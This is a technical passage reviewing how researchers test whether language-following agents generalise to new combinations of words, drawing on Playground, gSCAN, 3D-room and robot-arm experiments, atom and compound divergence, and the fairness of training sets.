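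Colas and colleagues note that an agent told to "grasp any flower" would need "complement reasoning", in which it infers that the flower must be the one object it does not know. The agent has some of the information it needs, because only the word was withheld and nothing in the published rules keeps flowers out of the training rooms. When the agent picks up a flower, the simulated partner describes it as a plant but not as a rose, a cactus or any other named type. The agent could conclude that this plant has no name of its own. But it would also have to assume that an unknown word belongs to an object without a name, and no training example rewards that assumption.

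Inventing goals does not help either, because the agent builds new commands only from words it already knows. The network that detects success also generalises poorly to the new word, so it could not reward the right behaviour. Colas and colleagues suspect that the unknown word disrupts the agent's behaviour in general.

Success on "grasp red tree" is weaker evidence than it looks, because Playground chooses the other objects in the room at random. If the other two objects are equally likely to have any of the 32 types and three colours, only about 4% of rooms contain a tree of another colour. An agent that ignored "red" and grasped any tree would succeed about 98% of the time. The test shows that an unfamiliar pairing doesn't disrupt the agent's behaviour, but it hardly tests whether the agent uses the colour word. Adding a green tree and a red lamp to every room would correct this.

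Colour is more useful for "grasp red flower". An agent that ignored the unknown noun and grasped any red object would succeed in about 70% of rooms, which would not show that it could identify flowers. A test of elimination should therefore use "grasp any flower" in rooms where the agent knows the names of all the other objects.

A better question is what an agent takes a new word to mean after some practice. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) adapted an experiment from child psychology, in which the agent learned one-word instructions in a 3D room with two objects. Some invented words, such as "dax", always referred to one kind of object, such as a black pencil, and the agent never saw black things or pencils in any other context. "Dax" could therefore mean "black" or "pencil", just as "red" in the tomato corpus could mean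 the colour or the look of a tomato.

In the test, the agent heard "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Its choice depended on the other words it was learning:

| Other words in training | Choice for "dax" |
|---|---|
| 8 colours, no shapes | Strongly by colour |
| 8 colours, 8 shapes | By colour |
| No colours, 20 shapes | By shape |

Hill, Clark and colleagues suggest that the agent favours colour in the balanced case because it can read colour directly from the pixels but has to work out shape. The result means that the balance of colour and object words in a grammar affects how an agent interprets an ambiguous word. An agent trained on many colours and few objects may fail a colour-object test partly for this reason.

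### Relative size words

Withholding a relative word such as "small" takes more care than withholding a colour. Hermann and colleagues tested "larger" and "smaller" on new shapes, whereas gSCAN tests a new pairing of a word with a particular size on familiar shapes. Ruis and colleagues removed every example in which a circle of size 2 was the smallest circle and the command called it small. The agent still saw circles of size 2 as targets in 29,966 examples, described by phrases such as "the green circle" or "the big circle". It also saw the word "small" applied to circles of sizes 1 and 3 and to squares and cylinders of size 2.

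The baseline scored 35.02% on the withheld cases, and GECA scored 33.19%. When the command also named a colour, as in "the small red circle", the baseline scored 53%, close to the 50% that an agent would get by ignoring "small" and picking one of the two red circles at random. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the network chooses at random and does not understand "small".

The score on commands without a colour was lower, about 17% if they made up half of the test. Scenes for "the small circle" contain two to eight circles, and picking one at random would succeed about 24% of the time. So the network did no better than chance on these commands either, and possibly worse.

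The average of 53% could come from memorised sizes rather than random choices. The larger circle in these scenes has size 3 or 4. Suppose the network has memorised that circles of size 3 can be small and that circles of size 4 never are. It would then wrongly choose the size-3 circle over the size-2 one and rightly choose the size-2 circle over the size-4 one, scoring 50% if both kinds of scene were equally common. The network had learned something about "small", since it handled the word well in ordinary cases, scoring 97.69% on the random split. Scoring the scenes with size-3 and size-4 circles separately would show whether it was guessing or following a memorised list of sizes.

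## Withholding verbs with particular objects and categories

A colour word helps an agent pick out the right object, while a verb determines what the agent does with it. When a researcher leaves some combinations of a verb and an object out of training, the agent must both understand a new command and carry it out. In the easier tests, it has practised the behaviour many times on other objects, but in the harder ones it has never produced the required sequence of actions.

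| New in the test | Example | What the agent has practised |
|---|---|---|
| A verb with an object | "lift a spaceship" | Finding spaceships, lifting other objects |
| A verb with a category | "grasp any animal" | Growing animals, grasping other things |
| A verb whose effect differs for the category | "grow any plant" | Growing animals, grasping plants |
| An adverb with a verb | "pull the square while spinning" | Pulling, and spinning while walking or pushing |

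### A familiar verb with a familiar object

Hill and colleagues trained an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. Each episode took place in a small 3D room with two objects. When the agent was then told to lift the objects it had only been trained to find, it did so almost perfectly without further training.

This test is stricter than it looks because the "find" commands forbid lifting. During training, the agent earned rewards for spaceships only by looking at them without lifting them. An agent that had learned never to lift spaceships would have followed every training command correctly but failed the test.

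Networks learn rules of this kind. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, trained a small Transformer to find the object a phrase describes, using scenes in which green squares appeared only as distractors. It did worse on "green square" than on a combination it had never seen in any role. When they removed about three quarters of the green squares from the training scenes, accuracy rose to 100%. The agent in the 3D room avoided this problem, perhaps because it had practised both verbs on many other objects.

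In a variant, the agent practised lifting all the objects, but the commands named only a colour, as in "lift a green object". It also practised finding objects by colour or by shape, and in the test it had to lift them by shape. It could therefore have lifted the pencil in training, but never in response to "lift a pencil". The agent again succeeded almost every time. Because success was near the maximum in both versions, the experiment can't show whether the agent generalises more easily when training withholds only the phrase than when it withholds the act.

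Putting an object somewhere is more complicated than lifting it, because the agent has to go to the right piece of furniture, hold the object above it without hitting the headboard, and let go gently. Hill and colleagues taught the agent to lift all of a set of small objects and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. They then told it to put the objects it had only learned to lift on the bed or the tray. Each room contained the bed, the tray and three small objects, so an agent that picked an object at random would succeed at most a third of the time. The trained agent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

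Hill and colleagues caution that the movements for lifting in their room do not depend on an object's shape, so an agent that can lift a pencil and recognise a spaceship needs no new movement to lift the spaceship. Shape matters somewhat more when the agent carries an object past an obstacle. A robot hand that needs different grips for a cup and a plate would face a much harder test with the same commands. The score also depends on practice, since an agent that had practised putting with only three objects succeeded with others 63% of the time in the same kind of room.

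Colas and colleagues report similar success, also without further training, when the agent in Playground had to grasp flies after learning the word "fly" only from "grow" commands.

### A familiar verb with a familiar category

Told to "grasp any animal", the agent in Playground did about as well as it had with flies, although it had seen the word "animal" only after "grow". This is good evidence that the agent's knowledge of a category word does not depend on the verb it learned the word with.

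An agent is more likely to succeed by luck in this test. If the room holds one animal and two objects of random types, which may also be animals, an agent that grasps one of the three at random succeeds at "grasp any animal" 54% of the time, compared with 35% for "grasp any fly". A researcher can lower the 54% to 33% by filling the other two places with plants, furniture or supplies. The test would then also show whether the agent confuses animals with plants, the other living category.

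### A verb whose effect changes with the category

To "grow any plant", the agent also has to discover that plants need water, not food. Colas and colleagues put the maximum success rate without further training at about 0.5, because the agent brings plants food and water equally often until it practises plant goals.

That limit applies only where both supplies are within reach. Colas and colleagues describe an environment in which the partner adds water when the goal is to grow a plant, and the third object in the room is random. If the test rooms followed this rule, only about 3% would contain food, and an agent that carried whichever supply it found would nearly always be right. They may have used different rooms for this comparison. Anyone repeating the test should put both food and water in every room so that it measures the choice between them.

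In the corresponding gSCAN test, Ruis and colleagues withheld examples of pushing a heavy square of size 3 from training. Their recurrent network got 92.52% of the withheld cases exactly right, with a standard deviation of 6.75 across three runs. It scored 96.64% on ordinary "push" commands, so the new combination lowered its accuracy little, if at all.

The network may have learned to repeat the action for size 3 without learning anything about heaviness. A later experiment makes this explanation more likely. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares Transformers trained with and without cross-modal attention in the encoder, a mechanism that relates the words to the scene while the network processes both. The table shows the percentage of sequences each version got exactly right.

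| Test | With cross-modal attention | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.95 | 96.69 |
| Yellow squares | 99.90 | 31.42 |
| Red squares | 99.25 | 32.39 |
| Size-2 circles as "small" | 99.02 | 43.19 |
| Pushing size-3 squares | 99.98 | 96.50 |

The weakened network failed on most unfamiliar descriptions of objects, but it pushed size-3 squares as reliably as it followed commands in the random split. The withheld combination therefore seems to have been no harder for this network than an ordinary command.

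To show that an agent has learned a class, a researcher needs a class with at least two separate consequences. Suppose that heavy objects take two pushes per cell and also sink in water. The agent pushes a new kind of object that it has never seen near water, and finds that it takes two pushes. If the agent then avoids pushing the object into a pond when told to keep it dry, it has used the object's class to predict something it never observed. In gSCAN, the only consequence of weight is that the action must be repeated, and the network had observed this with size-3 objects tens of thousands of times.

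### Practising on composed goals

The agent in Playground can get past the limit of 0.5 because it sets its own goals, including goals composed from the sentences it knows. For plants, the process works as follows:

1. By swapping words that are interchangeable in other sentences, the agent turns "grasp blue rose" into "grow blue rose", one of the withheld commands.
2. It chooses between known and composed goals with equal probability, so composed goals take up about half of its episodes.
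3. When it tries to grow the rose, the network that judges success gives a reward only if the rose has grown.
4. The policy, the network that chooses the agent's actions, trains on these rewards. The agent gradually brings plants more water and less food.

The agent also learns from old episodes by checking which other goals they would have fulfilled. If it once watered a plant by accident, the judging network can count that episode as a success for "grow any plant". This depends on the judging network recognising success on commands that nobody has described to the agent. It did this well in four of Playground's five kinds of test and failed only with the unknown word "flower".

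Colas and colleagues measured success over all 64 withheld commands, in ten runs per condition. Agents that composed goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that did not. Only the 51% is a zero-shot score, because the agents that composed goals had practised most of the test commands. Their 76% measures whether an agent can teach itself a withheld behaviour.

Both averages mostly reflect performance on growing plants other than flowers, because every command counts equally and 44 of the 64 are about this. Suppose the agent without composed goals always succeeded on the 12 commands that test new pairings, flies and animals, always failed on the eight with "flower", and succeeded half of the time on the other 44. It would then score 34 out of 64, or 53%, close to the reported 51%. Under the same assumptions about the other 20 commands, the agent that composed goals would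 have succeeded on about 83% of those 44.

Colas and colleagues also varied which goals the agent composed:

- An agent that received only the withheld commands as composed goals, with no useless sentences among them, did no better than the word-swapping agent.
- An agent that kept only half of its composed goals still improved. It did about as well on plant commands that it had not composed as on those it had.
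- When they added a random string of words for every useless sentence the method produced, the improvement over the agent without composed goals was no longer significant.
- Goals made entirely of random strings had no significant effect on success either, so the benefit does not come simply from adding noise to the training.

The result for half of the goals is the most interesting, because practice with some plant commands evidently helped with others. The agent may have learned that plants need water, or it may have come to prefer water for everything, which would give the same score because water also makes animals grow. Counting how often it still brings food to animals after this practice would distinguish the two explanations.

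Composed goals can also replace some of the partner's help. Agents that composed goals and had a partner only during the first 10% of episodes did better on the withheld commands than agents that had a partner throughout but did not compose goals.

The improvement depended on how the policy processes the room. In the standard version, one small network processes each object separately, along with the state of the agent's body and the goal. The policy adds up the results for all objects, and another network turns the sum into an action. Because the same network handles every object, what it learns from carrying water to a lion also applies to a rose. Colas and colleagues compared this with a flat policy, which takes all the objects at once as one long list of numbers.

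| Policy | Training commands | Withheld commands, no composed goals | Withheld commands, with composed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object by object | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Flat | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The flat policy gained nothing from composed goals. It had also learned less than half of the training commands, which partly explains its low scores on the withheld ones. A fairer comparison would train the flat policy for longer or on fewer commands, until both policies did equally well in training.

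### Adverbs, directions and longer sequences

Several of gSCAN's tests require a sequence of actions unlike any in the training data.

Ruis and colleagues withheld every command that combines "pull" with "while spinning". The training set had 66,229 examples with "while spinning" and 68,700 with "pull". Spinning means making four left turns for every cell, so the network had often produced four left turns followed by a walk or a push, but never by a pull. The network got 22.70% of the test sequences exactly right. With GECA's additional training examples, it got 11.83%.

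Length is a confound in the spinning test. The correct sequences average 43 actions in the test and 14 in the training set, and the longest test sequence has 104 actions, compared with 74 in training (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023, *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*).

In another test, the network saw the adverb "cautiously" in a single training example and then scored 0%. The score rose to only 0.47% with five examples, 2.04% with ten and 4.63% with fifty. This test measures how fast a network learns a new word, so failing it is weak evidence about systematic generalisation.

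For the direction test, Ruis and colleagues withheld all targets to the south-west of the agent. Their network scored 0%, and so did the version with GECA. An agent that starts facing east and travels horizontally first needs the following turns on an ordinary walk:

| Target | Correct sequence |
|---|---|
| North-east | walk, turn left, walk |
| South-east | walk, turn right, walk |
| North-west | turn left twice, walk, turn right, walk |
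| South-west | turn left twice, walk, turn left, walk |

From the north-west examples, the network learned to turn left twice and walk. But the next turn in those examples was always to the right, and the south-west route needs another left turn. Going south first requires two right turns with a walk between them, which is also new. The sequences in this test average 18 actions, only slightly more than in training, so length cannot explain the score of zero.

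For the length test, Ruis and colleagues trained a separate network on a larger grid, using only examples with up to 15 actions. Every command in the test also occurred in training, but the distances were longer and the correct sequences had up to 47 actions. The network scored 94.98% on new examples with up to 15 actions, but 19.32% with 16 actions, 1.71% with 17, and below 1% with 18 or more. The average over the whole test was 2.10%. This steep fall suggests that the network had learned when sequences usually end rather than to keep going until it reached the target.

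### Results on gSCAN since 2020

Later networks soon solved about half of these tests. The table compares the original recurrent network with the Transformer that Qiu and colleagues trained, the improved Transformer of Sikarwar and colleagues, and a method of Spilsbury and colleagues that lets a Transformer consult examples it generated itself. The scores are percentages of exactly correct sequences, and a dash means the researchers did not run that test. All four networks learned only from gSCAN's training data.

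| Test | Recurrent network (2020) | Transformer (2021) | Improved Transformer (2022) | Generated examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 97.7 | 99.95 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Yellow squares | 55.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Red squares | 23.5 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98 |
| Size-2 circles as "small" | 35.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99 |
| Pushing size-3 squares | 92.5 | 99.98 | 99.9 | 99 |
| South-west targets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
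| "Cautiously" from one example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 80 |
| Longer sequences | 2.1 | – | – | – |

Some specialised networks do slightly better on the hard tests. Qiu and colleagues list 11.52% on south-west targets for Kuo and colleagues' network and 33.6% on pulling while spinning for Gao and colleagues' network, though the second score varied by about 21 points between runs.

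The remaining difficulty is producing the actions. Qiu and colleagues found that their Transformer ended in the right place 98% of the time in the "cautiously" test and 88% in the spinning test, although its complete sequence was usually wrong. Sikarwar and colleagues added the target's location to the command, so the network no longer had to work out which object the command meant. The network still scored 0% on south-west targets and on "cautiously", and 23.4% on pulling while spinning.

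Three different networks scored between 22% and 23% on the spinning test, and the score of Qiu and colleagues' Transformer varied by only 0.01 points across five runs. The networks probably solve the same fifth of the test every time. These may be the scenes in which something blocks the object, so the agent cannot pull it and only needs to walk while spinning, which it has practised. Scoring blocked and unblocked scenes separately would test this.

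Spilsbury and colleagues distinguish inductive generalisation, in which a new combination of inputs calls for a familiar output, from productive generalisation, in which the output itself is a new combination. Finding a red square for the first time is inductive because the walk to it is an ordinary walk, but pulling while spinning for the first time is productive because it takes a new sequence of actions. Much of what the agent in the 3D room did was inductive, since lifting a spaceship takes the same movements as lifting a pencil. *Syntax-Guided Transformers (2023)*, whose network also uses the grammatical structure of the command, attributes its own failures on south-west targets, "cautiously" and spinning to the need for productive generalisation.

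Spilsbury and colleagues made progress on the spinning test with a method called DemoGen. For a command such as "pull the small red circle while spinning", it works in three steps:

1. A small language model blanks out about a fifth of the command and fills the gaps, which gives similar commands such as "push the small red circle while spinning" or "pull the small red circle hesitantly".
2. A second network, trained on the ordinary gSCAN data, writes the actions for each of these commands in the same scene. It has practised such combinations, so many of its answers are right.
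3. A third network reads up to 16 of these worked examples together with the original command, and writes the answer.

While the third network trains, the program keeps reassigning the action symbols at random, so the symbol for "walk" may stand for "pull" in the next step. The network therefore can't memorise what each symbol means and has to copy patterns from the examples. With the symbols reshuffled, "four left turns, then pull" has the same form as "four left turns, then push", which is common in training. The score on the spinning test fell from 80% to 18% without the reshuffling, to 21% without the examples that contained "pull", and to 30% without those that contained the adverb.

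The method fails on the other two tests because few training sequences have the required form. Even with the symbols reshuffled, only about 6% have the same form as a south-west walk, and virtually none have the form of a cautious one. For south-west targets, only 24% of the examples were also correct, because the second network cannot reach such targets either. When Spilsbury and colleagues used a hand-written rule to supply suitable examples, success on south-west targets rose to 50%, but success on "cautiously" stayed at 0%.

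*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports a score of 100% on all eight gSCAN tests that do not involve longer sequences. The language model GPT-3 only translates the command into a few facts, such as the adverb and the shape of the target, and a logic program then works out the actions. "Cautiously" is no harder than any other word for such a system, because GPT-3 only has to copy it into the right slot. The score shows that gSCAN's commands are easy to interpret and that its rules fit in a short program, but it does not show that a network can learn those rules from examples, which the benchmark was built to test.

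Checking in advance whether a new verb test requires new behaviour makes failures easier to interpret. A program can write out the correct actions for each test command, ignore how many times each step repeats, and search the training set for the same pattern of turns, walks and pushes. If the pattern is there, a failure suggests that the agent misunderstood the command or chose the wrong object. Otherwise, the agent may have understood the command but been unable to produce the sequence.

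## Deciding how much to withhold and measuring the gap

The number of withheld commands is a poor guide to how hard a test is. A grammar with four verbs, four colours and four objects produces 64 commands. A researcher could train an agent on 16 of them and test it on the other 48, or train it on 48 and test it on 16. The second test can be harder despite the extra training commands, depending on which commands the researcher picks. To compare such tests, a researcher needs to measure how far the test commands differ from the training commands. The researcher also needs to check that the training commands contain enough information to work out the right answers.

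### Atom and compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues developed the usual measure in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), for datasets generated by a set of rules. They divide every example into atoms, the single words or rules that produced it, and compounds, the combinations of those atoms. In a good test of new combinations, every atom also occurs in training about as often, while the compounds differ as much as possible from those in training.

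To put numbers on this, let pₖ be the share of item k (an atom or a compound) in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how much the two sets overlap:

C(α) = Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1 − α), summed over all items k

It is 1 when every share is the same in both sets and 0 when the sets have no item in common. The two divergences are then

- atom divergence = 1 − C(0.5), calculated over atoms;
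- compound divergence = 1 − C(0.1), calculated over compounds.

The exponent 0.5 weights training and test equally, so any difference in how often a word occurs raises the atom divergence. With 0.1, a compound's share of the training set matters much less than whether it occurs there at all. Suppose the test consists of four colour-object pairs that the researcher meant to withhold but that still make up 1% of the training commands. The overlap is then 0.01^α. With an exponent of 0.1 this is 0.63, so the compound divergence is only 0.37, whereas 0.5 would give 0.90. A small leak, such as a phrase the researcher forgot to remove from the training set, therefore lowers the compound divergence sharply.

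Keysers and colleagues accept an atom divergence of at most 0.02. This limit suits large test sets better than small ones. In the tomato grid, the only test command was "grasp red cup", so every colour word in the test was "red", but only a quarter of those in training were. The colour words alone therefore have an atom divergence of 0.5, even though the agent has practised "red". Withholding one cell from every row and column reduces it to 0.

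### Two ways to split 64 commands

A researcher can choose 16 of the 64 commands for training so that every pair of words occurs exactly once. The table shows one such choice. Each cell gives the object for that verb and colour.

| | red | green | blue | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **grasp** | cat | cup | ball | lamp |
| **push** | cup | ball | lamp | cat |
| **lift** | ball | lamp | cat | cup |
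| **find** | lamp | cat | cup | ball |

Each object appears once in every row and every column, so the agent practises "grasp" with every colour and every object, and "red" with every object. The test consists of the other 48 commands, such as "grasp red cup". The agent has practised each pair of words in this command, in "grasp green cup", "push red cup" and "grasp red cat", but never all three words together.

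To train on 48 commands instead, the researcher can withhold one object for each colour (red cats, green cups, blue balls and yellow lamps) with all four verbs. Each of the 16 test commands then contains a colour-object pair that the agent has never practised.

| Items compared | Train on 16 commands covering every pair | Withhold one object for each colour |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0 | 0 |
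| Colour-verb pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Verb-object pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Colour-object pairs | 0 | 1 |
| All pairs together | 0 | 0.33 |
| Whole commands | 1 | 1 |

Both splits reach the maximum divergence if the researcher counts whole commands as compounds, but both have a divergence of 0 if only colour-verb pairs count. A single figure for compound divergence therefore means little without a list of the compounds. Pooling all the pairs gives 0.33 for the colour-object split, which does not show that one kind of pair is entirely new and the other two are entirely familiar.

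Keysers and colleagues pool compounds of many sizes. To avoid counting the same novelty twice, they give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside one particular larger compound. This makes sense for a large set of rules, but in a grammar with three or four slots a researcher can report each kind of pair separately.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a simpler measure, the share of distinct combinations in the test that never occur in training. It ignores how often each combination occurs. In the colour-object split, the test commands contain 36 distinct pairs, of which four are new, giving 0.11. The Chernoff figure is higher because every test command contains one of those four pairs, so they make up a third of all the pairs counted. The simpler measure is easier to read, but it cannot detect when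 the agent has practised a word much less often than the test uses it.

### Letting a program choose the split

Keysers and colleagues also used their measure to construct tests. Their program starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, choosing the one that keeps the two divergences closest to the desired values. It occasionally removes examples so that early choices can be reversed. This produces a split with the greatest compound divergence the program can find while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02.

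They applied this to SCAN and to their own dataset of 239,357 English questions, each paired with a database query. On SCAN, the compound divergence was 0.05 for a random split, 0.44 for the split by output length and about 0.74 for the splits the program made. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three kinds of network.

| Network | Questions, random split | Questions, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
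|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Between these extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy on the question dataset, whereas the difference in length between training and test examples explained 11% to 22%.

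A split like this withholds many kinds of combination at once, so when a grounded agent fails, the researcher cannot tell which kind caused the failure. Command grammars are designed to prevent this problem. Automatic splits are more useful for comparing two agents on a broad test, and for keeping researchers from choosing combinations that their own agent handles well.

### Checking Playground's test set

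Colas and colleagues write that Playground's test commands maximise compound divergence while having "a null atom divergence" from the training commands. But if each command counts once and each zone name counts as one word, their published lists give an atom divergence of about 0.22 between the 191 training commands and the 64 test commands, more than ten times the limit of 0.02.

| Words | Atom divergence |
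|---|---|
| Colour words and "any" | 0.001 |
| Verbs | 0.16 |
| Object and category words | 0.47 |
| All words together | 0.22 |

The colours in the training and test commands match almost perfectly, but "grow" begins 77% of the test commands and only 24% of the training commands. The object words differ even more, because most test commands are about plants and none are about lamps, lions or water.

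Colas and colleagues may have meant the phrase more loosely, since they explain it by adding that the test words also belong to the training words. That is true of every word except "flower", which occurs in eight test commands and no training commands. Removing those eight commands would lower the divergence only from 0.22 to 0.21, yet they are the ones the agent could not carry out. Researchers should therefore search for missing words separately, because a low divergence does not rule them out.

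The test commands contain 19 different verb-object pairs, 15 of them new, such as "grow" with "rose". They also contain 58 different colour-object pairs, seven of them new, and no new verb-colour pairs. The average score over all 64 commands therefore mostly measures how well the agent handles new verb-object pairs.

### Whether the training commands settle the answer

A large gap between training and test performance is informative only if the agent could have worked out the right answers from its training data. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. Even a perfect learner could fail an unfair test, so failing one would not be evidence of a weakness in the network.

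They define fairness using a deliberately simple learner. The learner is given the steps that make up the task and the result of every step during training, which it stores in a table. A training set is fair if the learner can solve the whole task by looking up these results. The set must therefore cover every input that each step can receive, but it need not include every example.

Their own illustration uses statements of the form "if p then q", which are false only when p is true and q is false. The second part can also carry the word "not", or a marker that changes nothing. This makes eight statements, and four are enough for training:

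- if true then false (false)
- if true then not false (true)
- if false then not true (true)
- if false then true (true)

The training statements show "not" applied to both true and false. They also show "if ... then" with all four combinations of true and false, because "not false" counts as true and "not true" counts as false. The learner can therefore work out "if true then not true", which it has never seen, by replacing "not true" with false and then looking up "if true then false", which is false. If the third statement were missing, nothing in training would show what "not true" means, and the test would be unfair.

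The same check works for commands. An agent can carry out "grasp red cup" by checking whether each object is red and whether it is a cup, then choosing the one that is both. In the tomato grid, the withheld command is fair because training includes red things, cups, and objects that match both words, one word or neither. "Grasp any flower" is unfair because no training example connects the word "flower" to an object. "Grow any plant" is unfair as a test of choosing the right supply, since examples of growing animals don't show that food has no effect on plants, but it is still a fair test of whether the agent goes to a plant.

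Fairness in this sense assumes that the learner sees the result of every step, as the table-writing learner does. But an agent in a simulated room usually gets only a reward at the end, and has to discover the steps as well as what each one does.

Geiger and colleagues built artificial datasets that were fair by this definition and required a network to judge whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Standard networks of the time still failed to generalise. Only networks designed for this task scored highly, and even they made mistakes. Since the training data were sufficient, the failures had to come from the networks.

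Moisio and colleagues think Geiger and colleagues' definition of fairness is too strict. They point out that Geiger and colleagues introduce their condition as sufficient for fairness and then treat it as a minimum requirement. People can understand a sentence whose subject is a long phrase of a kind they have never met in that position, so it seems reasonable to ask the same of a network. The networks in Moisio and colleagues' experiments eventually succeeded at such a task more than 90% of the time, although the task does not meet the definition.

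A theorem helps to explain the disagreement. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proved when a network is guaranteed to handle new combinations. The steps of its computation must match those of the task, each intermediate result must keep everything the task needs and nothing else, and each step must have received in training every input it will receive in the test. Li assumes the last condition when proving that the conditions are necessary, so the theorem does not show that networks always need it. A network that fails to meet it may still generalise correctly, but without the guarantee.

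A researcher can list the steps of each withheld command and check that training includes an example of each. If an example is missing, the test can stay in the experiment, but a failure should not count as evidence that the agent cannot combine words.

### Covering pairs instead of whole commands

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how few commands are enough, using a simulated robot arm that puts an object into a container and then presses a button. Four objects, four containers and four buttons give 64 tasks, the same arrangement as the 64 commands above. The robot receives three symbols instead of an English sentence, so the experiment tests how it combines instructions but not how it reads words.

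Researchers trained robots on different numbers of tasks, keeping the total number of demonstrations the same. Every object, container and button appeared at least once in each training set. Robots trained on 4 tasks succeeded on less than 1% of attempts at the other tasks, and those trained on 8 succeeded on 24%. When the 16 training tasks covered every pair exactly once, as in the table of verbs and colours, success on the 48 unseen tasks was 78.2%. A robot trained on all 64 tasks did about as well, succeeding 78.6% of the time.

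Wang and colleagues also counted, for each unseen task, how many of its three pairs had appeared in training. Among robots trained on the same number of tasks, success generally rose with this count. Researchers can likewise score test commands with one, two and three unfamiliar pairs separately.

Pair coverage also helps when demonstrations are hard to collect. With a small or medium total number of demonstrations, the robot did better when the researchers collected them all on the 16 chosen tasks than when they spread them over all 64. The difference shrank as the total grew.

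Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why robots trained on few tasks fail. They trained a robot on just four tasks, in which each object always went with the same container and the same button, much as tomatoes might always be red in a text corpus. The robot did well on those tasks but succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts at the others. After a little more training, with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate rose to 54.7%. A robot trained from scratch on the same budget did much worse. The researchers conclude that the first robot had already learned to grasp, place and press, but not which parts of the instruction should control which action.

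The robot had watched one demonstration of each new task before scoring 54.7%, so that figure is not strictly a score on unseen tasks. The robot's success on the original four tasks also fell. A comparison that fixed the number of extra demonstrations gives better evidence for the value of pair coverage. With either 16 or 32 demonstrations, 16 tasks covering every pair helped more than randomly chosen tasks.

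The evidence from human demonstrations is much weaker. Wang and colleagues recorded people operating a simulated arm in a similar task with 27 combinations, and trained a robot on nine that covered every pair. It succeeded in 12% of attempts at the training tasks and 13% at the other 18. The lack of a gap is encouraging, but the robot did too poorly on the training tasks for us to learn much about how it handles new ones.

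### When one word changes what another requires

In the pick, place and press task, the container has no effect on which button is correct. Wang and colleagues built another task in which the parts depend on each other. The robot has to put one object into a container and then another object into a different container. The instruction names both objects and the second container, but not the first container. The robot therefore has to avoid putting the first object into the container it will need later.

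The important pair is therefore the first object and the second container. In a version with 36 tasks there are 12 such pairs. Wang and colleagues always trained on 12 tasks but varied whether those tasks covered 12, 9, 6 or 4 of the pairs. With more pairs covered, the robot did better on unseen tasks and put the two objects into the same container less often. It did better on the training tasks when fewer pairs were covered, probably because it had more practice with each pair, so ranking the training sets by training-task score alone would have put the one with the worst results on unseen tasks first.

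They also compared robots that received the full instruction with robots that received only the part for the current step, which a separate program selected. When the parts were independent, the robots given one part at a time did well on unseen tasks even after little training. In the dependent task, these robots could not know which container to avoid, however much they trained, because the part they received did not include the relevant word.

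Playground's "grow" is a dependent verb in the same sense, because the verb and the category together determine which supply works. A training set meant to produce a capable agent should include "grow" with every category. To test whether the agent can infer the rule, the researcher has to withhold "grow" with one category, and should expect a lower score than for a verb like "lift", which works the same way on everything.

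### Number of words

The size of the vocabulary matters as well as the coverage of combinations. Hill and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary size with the word "not". Their agent stood in a 3D room with two objects and followed commands such as "find a box" and "find [something that is] not a box". It practised finding every object by name, but practised "not" with only some of the names. The test used "not" with the rest.

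| Objects practised with "not" | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

With two objects in the room, guessing would give a score of 0.50. The agent that had practised "not" with six objects scored lower, so it tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a label for the other five objects it had practised with. Learning such labels fits all the training commands but is useless for a new name. That would lead to guessing, which doesn't explain a score below 0.50. The agent may also have sometimes ignored "not" and followed the rest of the command, which it had practised.

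The experiment shows that fairness is partly a matter of degree. Six examples leave several readings of "not" open. A hundred make the wrong readings harder to sustain, though they don't strictly rule out a long list of exceptions.

Uselis and colleagues examined variety more systematically, with pictures. They varied the number of values that each property could take, and the number of combinations in which each value appeared during training. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when either number increased. Adding more pictures of the same combinations had helped very little. The share of all possible combinations in the training set made a large difference:

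| Combinations in training | What the network learned | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Misleading features | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Features that identify each property | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Features that add up independently | Above 90% on most datasets |

These thresholds come from one kind of image network and will not carry over exactly to agents.

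In principle, far fewer combinations could be enough. Uselis and colleagues proved this for a network whose internal representation of an object is the sum of a part for each property, so that "red cup" is the vector for "red" plus the vector for "cup". Such a network can calculate an unseen combination from three familiar ones:

red cup = red tomato + green cup − green tomato

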